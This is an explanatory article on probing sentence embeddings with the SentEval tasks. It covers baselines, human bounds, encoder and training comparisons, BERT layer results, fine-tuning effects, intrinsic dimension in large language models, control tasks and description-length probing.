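SOMO stands for "semantic odd man out". In half of the sentences, a random noun or verb replaces the original one, as in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful" (originally "ploy"). The new word forms pairs with its neighbours that are about as common as the original pairs, so a classifier should not be able to detect the change from rare pairs, as it can in BShift. No sentence appears in both its original and altered forms, and no word serves as a replacement in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

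CoordInv (coordination inversion) uses sentences made of two coordinate clauses, half of which have had their clauses swapped. The probe must tell whether the clauses are in their original order. One of Conneau and colleagues' original sentences is "They might be only memories, but I can still feel each one". In the altered version, the clause about feeling comes first and the clause about memories follows "but". The altered sentence is still grammatical and only slightly odd in meaning, which makes this one of the harder tasks. The sentences are balanced for clause length, so the probe cannot rely on a tendency for the shorter clause to come first.

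### Chance, baselines and human bounds

The probe is a network with one hidden layer of 50, 100 or 200 units, and Conneau and colleagues chose the size on the validation set. For WC they used logistic regression, which worked better with so many classes. They published the following accuracies for simple baselines, along with an estimate of the best score one could reasonably expect.

| Task | Classes | Chance | Sentence length only | Single words | Words and word pairs | Averaged fastText vectors | Human bound |
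|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 6 | 20.0 | 100 | 22.7 | 23.0 | 66.6 | 100 |
| WC | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 97.8 | 95.0 | 91.6 | 100 |
| TreeDepth | 8 | 17.9 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 24.6 | 37.1 | 84.0 |
| TopConst | 20 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 53.0 | 68.1 | 84.0 |
| BShift | 2 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 | 63.8 | 50.8 | 98.0 |
| Tense | 2 | 50.0 | 56.5 | 77.7 | 75.9 | 89.1 | 85.0 |
| SubjNum | 2 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 82.1 | 88.0 |
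| ObjNum | 2 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 64.0 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| SOMO | 2 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 54.2 | 81.2 |
| CoordInv | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 55.7 | 54.8 | 85.0 |

"Chance" is the score for always giving the same answer. If all classes were the same size, as the paper says, chance would be 16.7 on SentLen, 0.1 on WC and 12.5 on TreeDepth. The published figures are higher, so the classes in these three tasks are probably somewhat uneven.

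The length column shows how well each task controls for sentence length. The control worked on TreeDepth, where a classifier given only the number of words scores just 0.2 points above chance. But on Tense, a classifier given only length scores 56.5, so length is a weak clue to the answer.

The two word columns come from naive Bayes classifiers, which learn how strongly each word, or each pair of neighbouring words, points to each class. Their scores on SOMO are far below chance. Conneau and colleagues rightly took this as confirmation that superficial cues do not reveal the replaced word, but a score of 38 is too low to be an accident with 10,000 test sentences. The likely reason is that the rule about replacement words penalizes a classifier for relying on individual words. Suppose "onion" is a replacement only in the test set. In training, it then appears only in intact sentences, so the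 classifier learns to associate it with them and misclassifies the test sentences where it is the replacement.

The human bound for SentLen and WC is 100, because a patient person could always find the answer. For TreeDepth, TopConst, Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum, one of the researchers, who had linguistic training, checked the parser's labels on 200 test sentences per task. The bound for these tasks is the share of labels that were correct. On Tense, about 15% were wrong. With samples this small, the bounds have a standard error of about 2.5 points.

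For BShift, SOMO and CoordInv, the researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to judge 1,000 sentences per task. People disagree with the official answer partly because some altered sentences are fine. One SOMO sentence begins "He pulled out the large round onion", which reads normally even though the original had "cork". The researchers collected at least ten judgments per sentence but kept only those from people who did well on control sentences. This left an average of 12 judgments per sentence for BShift, 2.9 for CoordInv and 2.5 for SOMO. A majority vote among two or three people isn't very reliable, so the SOMO and CoordInv bounds may well be too low.

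### Why averaged vectors succeed on Tense and fail on BShift

Averaged fastText vectors score 89.1 on Tense and 50.8 on BShift. The BShift score is expected, since swapping two words doesn't change the average.

On Tense, the averaged vectors benefit from repetition, because the verbs in a sentence usually share a tense. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense is the most common tense in the sentence. Suppose one entry of each word vector were 1 for past-tense verbs, −1 for present-tense verbs and 0 for all other words. That entry would average 0.2 over a ten-word sentence with two past-tense verbs, and a probe that predicts "past" for every positive value would be right. The probe would be wrong on a ten-word sentence with a present-tense main verb and two past-tense verbs elsewhere, where the average would be 0.1, but such sentences are rare.

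The control on target words stops the probe from memorizing the main verb, but the other verbs remain, and the single-word classifier reaches 77.7 with cues such as "lied" and "chuckles". Word vectors add another 11 points, probably because an unfamiliar past-tense verb has a vector similar to those of other past-tense verbs. A high score on Tense is therefore weak evidence that an embedding shows which verb is the main one.

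Conneau and colleagues give the same explanation for SubjNum and ObjNum, where the target matches the majority in 75.9% and 78.7% of test sentences. The explanation is weaker for SubjNum, because the averaged vectors score 82.1, over 6 points more than the majority rule would give. The probe must be using something else too, perhaps verbs such as "was" and "were", which agree with the subject.

The score of 68.1 on TopConst surprised them more. They suggested that word vectors reflect parts of speech, which hint at the structure of the sentence. For example, a question word with an auxiliary verb points to certain types of question.

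### What training adds

Conneau and colleagues then compared three encoder architectures. Two are bidirectional LSTMs (BiLSTMs), which keep a running summary of the sentence in each direction. "BiLSTM-last" uses the final summary as the embedding, while "BiLSTM-max", the architecture behind InferSent, uses max pooling. The third, a gated convolutional network (ConvNet), combines each word with its neighbours in eight successive layers, then also applies max pooling. All three start from the same fastText vectors, which stay fixed.

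Each architecture was trained on seven tasks. Three were translation from English into French, German or Finnish, each with about two million sentences from the European Parliament. The fourth was autoencoding, which meant reproducing English sentences from the same source. The fifth was parsing, which meant turning each sentence into its parse tree, written as a string of symbols. The other two were SkipThought's task of predicting the next sentence, with 30 million sentences from BookCorpus, and entailment, with about a million labelled pairs. The SkipThought data excluded the probing sentences, but that encoder still had the advantage of training on the same kind of prose.

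BiLSTM-max got these scores, with French as the example for translation:

| Task | Autoencoder | Translation | Parsing | SkipThought | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | 99.1 | 80.1 | 93.3 | 66.0 | 71.7 |
| WC | 17.5 | 58.3 | 10.3 | 35.7 | 87.3 |
| TreeDepth | 45.5 | 51.7 | 63.8 | 44.6 | 41.6 |
| TopConst | 74.9 | 81.9 | 89.6 | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| BShift | 71.9 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 73.8 | 65.1 |
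| Tense | 86.4 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.3 | 86.7 |
| SubjNum | 87.0 | 90.3 | 95.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |
| ObjNum | 83.5 | 89.1 | 95.1 | 80.6 | 80.3 |
| SOMO | 73.4 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.6 | 62.1 |
| CoordInv | 71.7 | 75.4 | 71.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 |

Not all of this is due to training, since an untrained BiLSTM-max already scores 73.3 on SOMO and 88.8 on WC.

The autoencoder scored only 17.5 on WC, which is odd because it was trained to reproduce every word. Conneau and colleagues suspected that the embedding contains the words in a complicated form that the probe can't decode. If so, a low probing score does not show that the information is missing.

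The target language made little difference. The BiLSTM-max encoders trained to translate into French, German and Finnish scored within 2.3 points of one another on every task, although Finnish is far less similar to English than French is.

Translation training beat entailment training on nine of the ten tasks, including TopConst (81.9 to 70.5). The exception was WC (58.3 to 87.3). Yet the entailment encoder did better on eight of the eleven downstream tasks for which the paper lists scores, including the MR film reviews (79.2 to 76.5) and SICK-E (84.5 to 79.3). The SICK-E result is less surprising because SICK-E is itself an entailment task. Conneau and colleagues suggested that entailment training better preserves information about individual words, and that this information matters more than grammar on the downstream tasks.

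Their results for the other two architectures count against part of this explanation:

| | BiLSTM-last | BiLSTM-max | ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| WC, translation | 55.6 | 58.3 | 41.3 |
| WC, entailment | 47.3 | 87.3 | 29.2 |
| TopConst, translation | 81.6 | 81.9 | 77.6 |
| TopConst, entailment | 70.5 | 70.5 | 63.9 |
| SOMO, translation | 52.0 | 73.2 | 66.1 |

The translation encoder scores higher than the entailment encoder on TopConst with every architecture, but the entailment encoder scores higher on WC only with BiLSTM-max. With the other two architectures, a probe can recover less information about words from the entailment encoder, yet that encoder still does better on 8 of the 11 downstream tasks. Word content therefore can't fully explain its advantage. The two kinds of encoder also learned from different texts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training task.

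Architecture can matter as much as training. The three entailment encoders in the table had similar entailment accuracies, between 83.5 and 85.3, but their WC scores range from 29.2 to 87.3. The translation encoders also produced French of similar quality, yet on SOMO BiLSTM-last is barely above chance while BiLSTM-max reaches 73.2. Smaller gaps are harder to interpret because the paper gives only one score for each combination of architecture and training. For example, the ConvNet scores 66.1 on SOMO after training on French and 72.8 after training on German, but the difference could be due to the language or to random variation.

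### Scores above the human bound

The parsing encoder scores 95.1 on SubjNum, above the human bound of 88.0. Conneau and colleagues had trained it on the output of the Stanford Parser, which also supplied the labels for the probing task. The encoder therefore exceeded the human bound by reproducing the parser's mistakes, not by identifying grammatical number better than people do.

If 12% of the labels are wrong, a probe that always gives the true number scores 88. To reach 95.1, the probe must have reproduced the wrong label on at least 7.1% of the examples, more than half of the mislabeled ones. The human bound on these tasks is therefore a limit only for someone who always answers correctly.

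Encoders trained without parse trees also exceed some of the bounds. The French translation encoder scores 90.3 on SubjNum, and even averaged word vectors score 89.1 on Tense, where the bound is 85.0. Part of the excess may be sampling error, since the 4.1-point gap on Tense is less than two standard errors for a bound estimated from 200 sentences. The probe could also have learned some of the parser's consistent mistakes from its 100,000 training labels.

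The parsing encoder scored 82.1 on BShift, against 73.7 for the translation encoder. Copied parser mistakes cannot explain this lead, because the BShift labels record whether the researchers swapped two words and did not come from the parser. Learning to parse evidently made the encoder more sensitive to word order. That sensitivity was of little use downstream, however, where the encoder scored 65.2 on MR, 13 points below averaged word vectors.

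Some later researchers have dropped tasks because they doubted the labels. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, probed every layer of five language models with around seven billion parameters each. They left out TopConst and TreeDepth because the results were hard to interpret, a problem they blamed on the automatic parses. They also left out Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum, where scores were near the maximum in every layer, and suspected that the models were using accidental cues in the data. The repetition of tense and number within sentences could well be such a cue. Since *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* omits BShift and SOMO, the only tasks that both studies use are SentLen, WC and CoordInv.

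## Taking a sentence vector from a transformer

The probing tasks require one vector per sentence, but a transformer such as BERT produces many. It splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, so a sentence of ten tokens yields 120 vectors with 768 entries each. To use SentEval, a researcher has to choose a layer and a pooling rule, which reduces that layer's token vectors to one.

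### Pooling rules and layers

Suppose one layer produces these vectors for "Dogs chase cats", including a special marker that the model puts before every sentence:

| | Marker | Dogs | chase | cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | (0.2, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.0) |

Taking the first token gives (0.2, 0.5), and taking the last gives (0.8, 0.0). The mean is (0.5, 0.3) and the maximum is (0.9, 0.6). With four rules and 12 layers, a researcher can get 48 different sentence embeddings from one model without changing its parameters.

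The first token's vector is a natural choice for BERT, which was pretrained partly to judge from that vector whether one sentence followed another. For language models that process text from left to right, researchers usually take the last token's vector instead. The mean of all the token vectors depends on word order, unlike a bag of vectors, because each token's vector reflects the tokens around it.

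Pooling also affected results before transformers, including on tasks other than SOMO. Among the French translation encoders of Conneau and colleagues, BiLSTM-last scored 11.4 points lower than BiLSTM-max on BShift but 3.4 points higher on SentLen.

The final layer is the usual default, but it isn't always the best. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores on MTEB, the larger benchmark, for every layer of several language models. On classification and similarity tasks, the scores rose through the early layers, dipped in the middle and recovered near the top. The best layer was usually one of the last few, but not always the final one.

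### The ten tasks on every layer of BERT

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, ran all ten probing tasks on each of BERT's 12 layers. They took the first token's vector, left BERT frozen, and chose the probe with SentEval's recommended search. These are their accuracies for the bottom layer, the best layer and the top layer:

| Task | Category | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
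|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| WC | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| TreeDepth | syntax | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| TopConst | syntax | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| BShift | syntax | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Tense | meaning | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| SubjNum | meaning | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| ObjNum | meaning | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
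| SOMO | meaning | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| CoordInv | meaning | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT holds surface information in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. This is right on average, since the best layer averages 3.5 for the surface tasks, 7.3 for syntax and 8.6 for meaning.

The individual tasks fit this pattern less well. SubjNum and ObjNum are classed as semantic tasks but peak at layers 6 and 7, as the syntactic tasks TreeDepth and TopConst do. BShift is classed as syntactic but peaks at layer 9, along with the semantic tasks Tense and CoordInv. Only SOMO peaks at the top. Some peaks are too flat to locate. Tense stays between 89.5 and 90.0 from layer 5 to layer 12, and the standard error from the choice of test sentences is about 0.3.

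The pattern is unclear partly because the line between syntax and meaning is somewhat arbitrary. If the two number tasks are counted as syntax, the average best layers become 7.0 for syntax and 10.0 for meaning, a much neater pattern. But this would prove very little, because the categories would have been chosen after seeing the results.

The pooling rule is a more serious problem. Before the first layer, the marker's vector is the same for every sentence, so anything a probe later reads from it about the sentence must have come from the other tokens through attention, the step in each layer that mixes information between tokens. The score of 24.9 on WC at layer 1 therefore probably means that little information about words has reached the marker after a single layer, not that the bottom of BERT lacks it. Even averaged fastText vectors score 91.6 on this task.

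Another experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. Jawahar and colleagues took 3,000 short phrases, such as "to demonstrate", and represented each by combining the vectors of its first and last tokens. They then grouped the phrases automatically and scored how well the groups matched the grammatical types, on a scale from 0 to 1. Phrase type is surely syntactic, yet the match was best at layer 1, at 0.38, and fell to 0.19 at layer 12. The two experiments test different properties, so their results don't contradict each other, but the layer at which "syntax" appears evidently depends on which syntactic property one tests and which tokens one uses.

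The evidence for the middle layers is stronger in a third experiment, in which a classifier predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural. The hard cases have nouns of the opposite number between subject and verb, like "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". With one such noun, accuracy rose from 40.4% at layer 1 to 75.7% at layer 8, then fell to 62.8% at the top layer. With four, the best accuracy was 48.9%, at layer 9, which is no better than chance.

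BERT's best layers beat every encoder of 2018 on BShift and CoordInv, but on four of the other tasks they trail the BiLSTM with max pooling that Conneau and colleagues had trained on French translation. On SOMO, BERT scores 65.2 and the BiLSTM 73.2. BERT's sentence vector here comes from a single token, while the BiLSTM's takes the maximum over all tokens, so the gap doesn't establish that BERT is worse at spotting an odd word.

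### Fine-tuning and the marker's vector

Most users of BERT fine-tune it, which changes the vectors at every layer. In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) examined how fine-tuning affects probing scores and how much of the change reflects linguistic knowledge. They used BERT and two of its descendants, RoBERTa and ALBERT. RoBERTa was pretrained longer and on more text, but without a sentence-level task. ALBERT uses the same parameters in all its layers.

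They fine-tuned each model separately on four datasets. The two most relevant here are CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST-2, the film review task. They then trained linear probes on every layer for BShift, SOMO and CoordInv, once with the first token's vector and once with the mean of the token vectors.

Before fine-tuning, the mean of the token vectors worked better than the first token's vector for all three models on all three tasks. On CoordInv, RoBERTa did especially badly with the first token, but with the mean it did better than any other combination. Mosbach and colleagues attribute the first token's poor result to RoBERTa's pretraining, which had no sentence-level task and so did little to make that token summarize the sentence.

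Fine-tuning had little effect on the lower layers. For BShift, the average changes in accuracy over layers 7 to 12 were:

| | CoLA, first token | CoLA, mean | SST-2, first token | SST-2, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Fine-tuning on CoLA, which trains a model to judge grammar, improved the detection of swapped words when the first token was used as the sentence vector. With the mean of the tokens, the gain was only a fifth to a third as large. The fine-tuned models' first-token scores also rarely exceeded what the original models had already reached with the mean. Most of the information about word order was therefore already in the original model, spread over the tokens, and fine-tuning moved some of it into the first token.

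Mosbach and colleagues checked this explanation by measuring how widely the marker spreads its attention. If the attention weights on the tokens are a₁, a₂ and so on, their entropy is

H = −(a₁ log a₁ + a₂ log a₂ + …).

The entropy H is 0 when all the weight is on one of four tokens, and log 4, or about 1.39, when each has a weight of 0.25. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on CoLA through the first token sharply raised the marker's entropy in the last three layers, but fine-tuning through the mean barely changed it. One would expect this if the model had to learn to use the marker to collect information from the whole sentence.

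The losses from fine-tuning on SST-2 are harder to explain away, since more than half of each loss on BShift remains when the mean is used. Fine-tuning on SST-2 also reduced the models' ability to predict missing words more than fine-tuning on CoLA did, so it probably changed the vectors more deeply. Even so, Mosbach and colleagues did not conclude that the models had lost information about word order, since it may still be there in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

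### Training datasets, alone and combined

Sahak, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *A State-Vector Framework for Dataset Effects*, used the same idea to describe datasets. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on six datasets, individually and in combination, with 2,490 examples from each. Each resulting model's accuracies on nine probing tasks form its state vector, S. They left out WC because they used only a tenth of the probing data, and 10,000 training sentences are too few for its 1,000 classes.

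The effect of a dataset X is the change in the state vector when X joins the training data I:

E(X) = S(X and I) − S(I).

Two datasets can also interact, which means that their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

Int(X, Y) = E(X and Y) − E(X) − E(Y).

Fine-tuning RoBERTa on CoLA alone raised its BShift accuracy by 5.78 points, while adding CoLA to training that already included SST-2 raised it by 13.08. The difference of 7.30 points is the interaction between the two tasks. It probably arises because fine-tuning on SST-2 alone lowers BShift accuracy, which leaves more for CoLA to restore. For BERT, the interaction was only 1.08 points.

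Averaged over the combinations, CoLA raised BShift by 6.4 points for BERT and 9.2 for RoBERTa, while SST-2 lowered SentLen by 4.1 points for BERT and 7.1 for RoBERTa. SST-2 lowered all nine of RoBERTa's scores, including TopConst by 5.9 points. Sahak and colleagues called effects outside a dataset's apparent subject "spill-over", and found it odd that learning about sentiment should make a model worse at recognizing word order or sentence structure.

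This is less surprising if we think of the embedding as having limited room. Judging a film review does not require the number of words, so fine-tuning for that task need not keep the number easy to recover. Sahak and colleagues wrote that their results echo Mosbach and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning can enhance or remove knowledge. That overstates the earlier result, which was mainly that probing accuracy can change without a change in knowledge.

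Many of the effects are also specific to one model. Of 33 average effects that were statistically significant for BERT or RoBERTa, only 13 were significant for both. Six datasets, nine tasks and two models gave 108 tests, so about five would pass the 5% threshold by chance. Sahak and colleagues therefore also looked for effects that appeared in at least 70% of the combinations. Only three did so for both models: CoLA raises BShift, and SST-2 lowers BShift and SentLen.

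Two of these three results match what Mosbach and colleagues found with full-sized datasets, which makes them fairly solid. They show that training data affects probing scores in recognizable ways, but they aren't enough to predict a new model's scores from a list of its datasets.

### Large language models

Two recent studies with Emily Cheng as first author, from 2024 and 2026, apply the tasks to language models that generate text. Both use the last token's vector at every layer and compare the probing scores with intrinsic dimension, a geometric property.

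A sheet of paper crumpled up in a room occupies three dimensions, but two numbers are enough to say where on the sheet a point lies. Its intrinsic dimension is 2. The vectors in a layer may similarly have 4,096 entries but vary in far fewer independent ways. One can estimate the number from the distances between neighbouring points. In a space of dimension d, the number of points within a distance r grows in proportion to r^d. To take in twice as many neighbours, one must therefore increase the distance by a factor of

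2^(1/d).

That factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a sheet, and 1.07 in ten dimensions. One can calculate d by measuring the factor around many points.

In the 2024 study, Cheng and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension in five models with 32 layers each, using 20-token passages from novels, Wikipedia and a large mixed collection. It was in the tens, and it rose to a peak across the layers before falling. In four models the peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, a model from Meta, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak disappeared when they shuffled the words.

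The probing scores changed at about the same place. SentLen accuracy fell steeply from the start of the peak or just before it. WC accuracy also fell but recovered somewhat after the peak, perhaps because producing a word again requires information about particular words. Accuracy on BShift, SOMO and CoordInv rose and then levelled off within the peak, as did accuracy in classifying the sentiment of film reviews and detecting toxic comments. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the peak marks the point where a model has turned the words into a more abstract representation.

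For most of the models, the match between the peak and the probing scores is weak evidence, because the peak covers more than a third of the layers and the scores could easily level off within it by chance. OPT is better evidence because its peak comes late and its probing scores level off correspondingly late.

In the 2026 study, Cheng and colleagues asked why the middle layers of language models are the best at predicting brain activity. They fitted a linear map from each layer's vectors to brain recordings of people listening to podcasts. In a 32-layer version of Pythia, intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 13. Layer 14 best predicted brain scans, and layer 11 best predicted recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Across the layers of all six language models, the rank correlation between intrinsic dimension and prediction quality was 0.88 for the scans and 0.83 for the electrodes.

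Random features with a higher intrinsic dimension than the models' layers predicted the brain scans poorly, so high dimension alone is not the cause. Cheng and colleagues argue that the cause is "meaning abstraction". The probing tasks are an important part of their evidence for this in language models, because accuracy on BShift, SOMO and CoordInv is highest near the peak.

Three tasks are limited evidence for this, and all three test whether a sentence has been altered. A model trained to predict the next word should be good at detecting unexpected words, and a probe might use that signal even if the layer contains no meaning. Moreover, BShift was classed as a syntactic task in 2018, but the 2026 study plots it under "semantic". The tasks do show that the middle layers contain more than a list of words, but they don't settle whether those layers contain meaning. Tasks such as Tense and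 SubjNum, which test for a fact about an intact sentence, were not much help because the 2024 study had found them too easy.

### Departures from the 2018 protocol

Nearly all these studies cite the same suite, but they do not run the same test:

| Study | Vector | Tasks | Length classes | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues, 2018 | one per sentence | all ten | 6 | hidden layer of 50 to 200 units, chosen on validation data; logistic regression for WC |
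| Jawahar and colleagues, 2019 | first token, each layer | all ten | as in 2018 | SentEval's recommended search |
| Mosbach and colleagues, 2020 | first token or mean, each layer | BShift, SOMO, CoordInv | – | linear |
| Sahak and colleagues, 2023 | from the fine-tuned encoder | all but WC, a tenth of the data | 6 | single layer |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2024 | last token, each layer | SentLen, WC, BShift, SOMO, CoordInv | 5 | hidden layer of 200 units, no search |
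| Cheng and colleagues, 2026 | last token, each layer | the same five | 3 | linear |
| *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models*, 2026 | mean | SentLen, TreeDepth, TopConst, CoordInv | recomputed in each language | hidden layer of 128 units |

There are good reasons for most of the changes. The 2024 study, for example, skipped the search for the best probe because each task took days to run. But even a small change can shift a score by more than the differences researchers usually discuss.

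Take the number of length classes. Suppose that every length from 5 to 28 words is equally common, and that a probe's estimate is always off by two words, half the time too high and half the time too low. With six classes of four lengths each, 14 out of 24 answers are right, for an accuracy of 58%. With three classes of eight lengths, the same probe gets 20 out of 24, or 83%. Chance also rises, from 17% to 33%. A SentLen score from the 2026 study thus cannot stand next to one from 2018, even if everything else were equal. (The 2024 study gives five classes although it used the original data, so either Cheng and colleagues merged two classes or the number is a slip.)

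Sahak and colleagues cut the test set to 1,000 sentences, which makes the standard error from the choice of sentences about three times as large. Leaving out tasks changes the averages. *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour* averages only seven of the ten tasks, leaving out BShift, SOMO and WC. In the 2018 results for the BiLSTM with max pooling, training on French translation beats training on entailment by an average of 5.0 points over all ten tasks, but by 8.5 points over those seven.

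*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models* recounted the length of each sentence after translation into other languages. This is sensible, but a sentence can then belong to one length class in English and another in French. In CoordInv, a fluent translation might also remove the oddness that the probe is supposed to detect.

Comparisons within a study are much safer than comparisons across studies. If a study tests every layer with the same sentences, pooling rule and kind of probe, a rise in score from one layer to the next at least reflects a difference in what the probe can recover from the sentence vector. To compare models from different papers, someone has to run both again with the same setup.

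## What a probe's accuracy measures

Running two encoders through the same setup makes their scores comparable, but it doesn't show what those scores measure. Suppose a probe scores 90% on SubjNum. The embedding may represent the number of the subject in a form that is easy to read. Or it may contain only simpler information, such as which words occur in the sentence, and the probe may have learned to work out the answer from its 100,000 training examples. An encoder could even store just the letters of the sentence as numbers. A large enough probe with enough examples could then learn any of the ten tasks, although the encoder had done no linguistic analysis.

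Conneau and colleagues wanted large training sets because an embedding might represent a property nonlinearly, and a probe that can detect this has many parameters to train. They also repeated their experiments with logistic regression, which has no hidden layer. For averaged fastText vectors, accuracy on SentLen fell from 66.6 to 54.8, although the vectors contained the same information. This is probably because sentence length is reflected in the norm of the average, which depends on the squares of the entries. A hidden layer helps a probe use the norm, while logistic regression can only compute a weighted sum of the entries.

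The choice of probe can also determine whether encoders seem to differ. On SOMO, the BiLSTM-max encoders trained on autoencoding, French translation, parsing and SkipThought's task score between 73.2 and 73.6 when the probe has a hidden layer. With logistic regression, the autoencoder scores 73.0 and the parsing encoder 68.6. The parsing encoder's embeddings apparently contain as much usable information as the autoencoder's, but logistic regression extracts less of it.

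### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They used single-word vectors from the first layer of ELMo. In the real task, the probe assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random part of speech for every word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed. If they drew "adverb" for "dog", every "dog" in the training and test data counted as an adverb.

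Knowing grammar doesn't help with such a task. The probe has to recognize each word from its vector and memorize the label that goes with it. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They did the same for a second task, in which the probe finds the word that each word grammatically depends on. In "Dogs chase cats", "dogs" depends on "chase". The control version again uses random assignment. It gives each vocabulary word one rule for every sentence, which is to choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last.

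| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency | bilinear (no hidden layer) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency | hidden layer of 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the large probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one, but it is also far better at learning random labels, so the gain is very weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. On dependencies, the large probe gains 3.3 points, and Hewitt and Liang accepted that a probe without a hidden layer may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure. Dropout, which Conneau and colleagues tuned for their probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Smaller hidden layers and stronger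 weight penalties worked better.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech slightly better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0 on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggested that a probe can recognize individual words more easily in the first layer and use them as a shortcut.

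The probe was the same in both cases, so selectivity depends on the vectors as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on a control task must be due to the probe alone. This doubt seems logically right to me, because a probe can learn random labels for words more easily when the vectors make those words easier to recognize.

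### From words to sentences

Control tasks work for words because a word like "dog" appears in both the training and the test data, so a label memorized in training still applies at test time. Whole sentences rarely recur. If a researcher gave each SentEval sentence its own random label, no probe, however large, could do better than chance on the test set. Selectivity would then equal accuracy minus chance.

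A useful control task for sentence embeddings needs a random rule about some feature that recurs from one sentence to the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of AI models, describes a control task simply as one that assigns random labels to inputs, which is too loose a definition for sentence embeddings.

For TopConst, for instance, one could assign a random class to each possible first word. Every sentence that begins with "Then" might belong to class 7, and every sentence that begins with "How" to class 2. The probe could classify new sentences by recovering the first word and recalling its class. But the result would depend on the chosen feature, because an encoder that doesn't preserve the first word would make a probe look selective even if the probe could easily memorize classes based on another feature.

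In Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum, the training and test sentences share no target words. This separation already blocks the kind of memorization that Hewitt and Liang worried about. It also means that a control giving each target word a random label would not work.

### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how much effort it takes to reach a probe's accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings, but only Alice has the correct labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the labels are easy to predict from the embeddings, her message can be short.

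In the version they call the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob knows nothing at first, so each label in the first block costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of classes. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to shorten the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If the first block has t₁ labels and there are S blocks, the total length is

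L = t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(block 2) + log₂ p₂(block 3) + … + log₂ p₍S−1₎(block S)].

Here p₁(block 2) is the probability that a probe trained on the first block assigns to the correct labels of the second, p₂ comes from a probe trained on the first two blocks, and so on. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the total, while a confident mistake adds a lot.

Take a two-class task with 800 training sentences and two encoders, A and B. Assume that each probe is exactly as confident as it is accurate. A probe with 90% accuracy then costs, on average,

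−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits per label.

At 80%, 70% and 60% the cost is 0.72, 0.88 and 0.97 bits. Suppose the probes learn at these rates:

| Labels sent | Sentences used for training | A: accuracy | A: bits | B: accuracy | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 50% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 80% | 72 | 60% | 97 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 90% | 94 | 70% | 176 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 90% | 188 | 80% | 289 |
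| Total | | | 454 | | 662 |

After training on all 800 sentences, both probes reach 90% accuracy, so a table of accuracies would show a tie. But sending the labels takes 208 more bits with B, because its probe needed more training sentences to learn the pattern. Sending them without a probe would take 800 bits.

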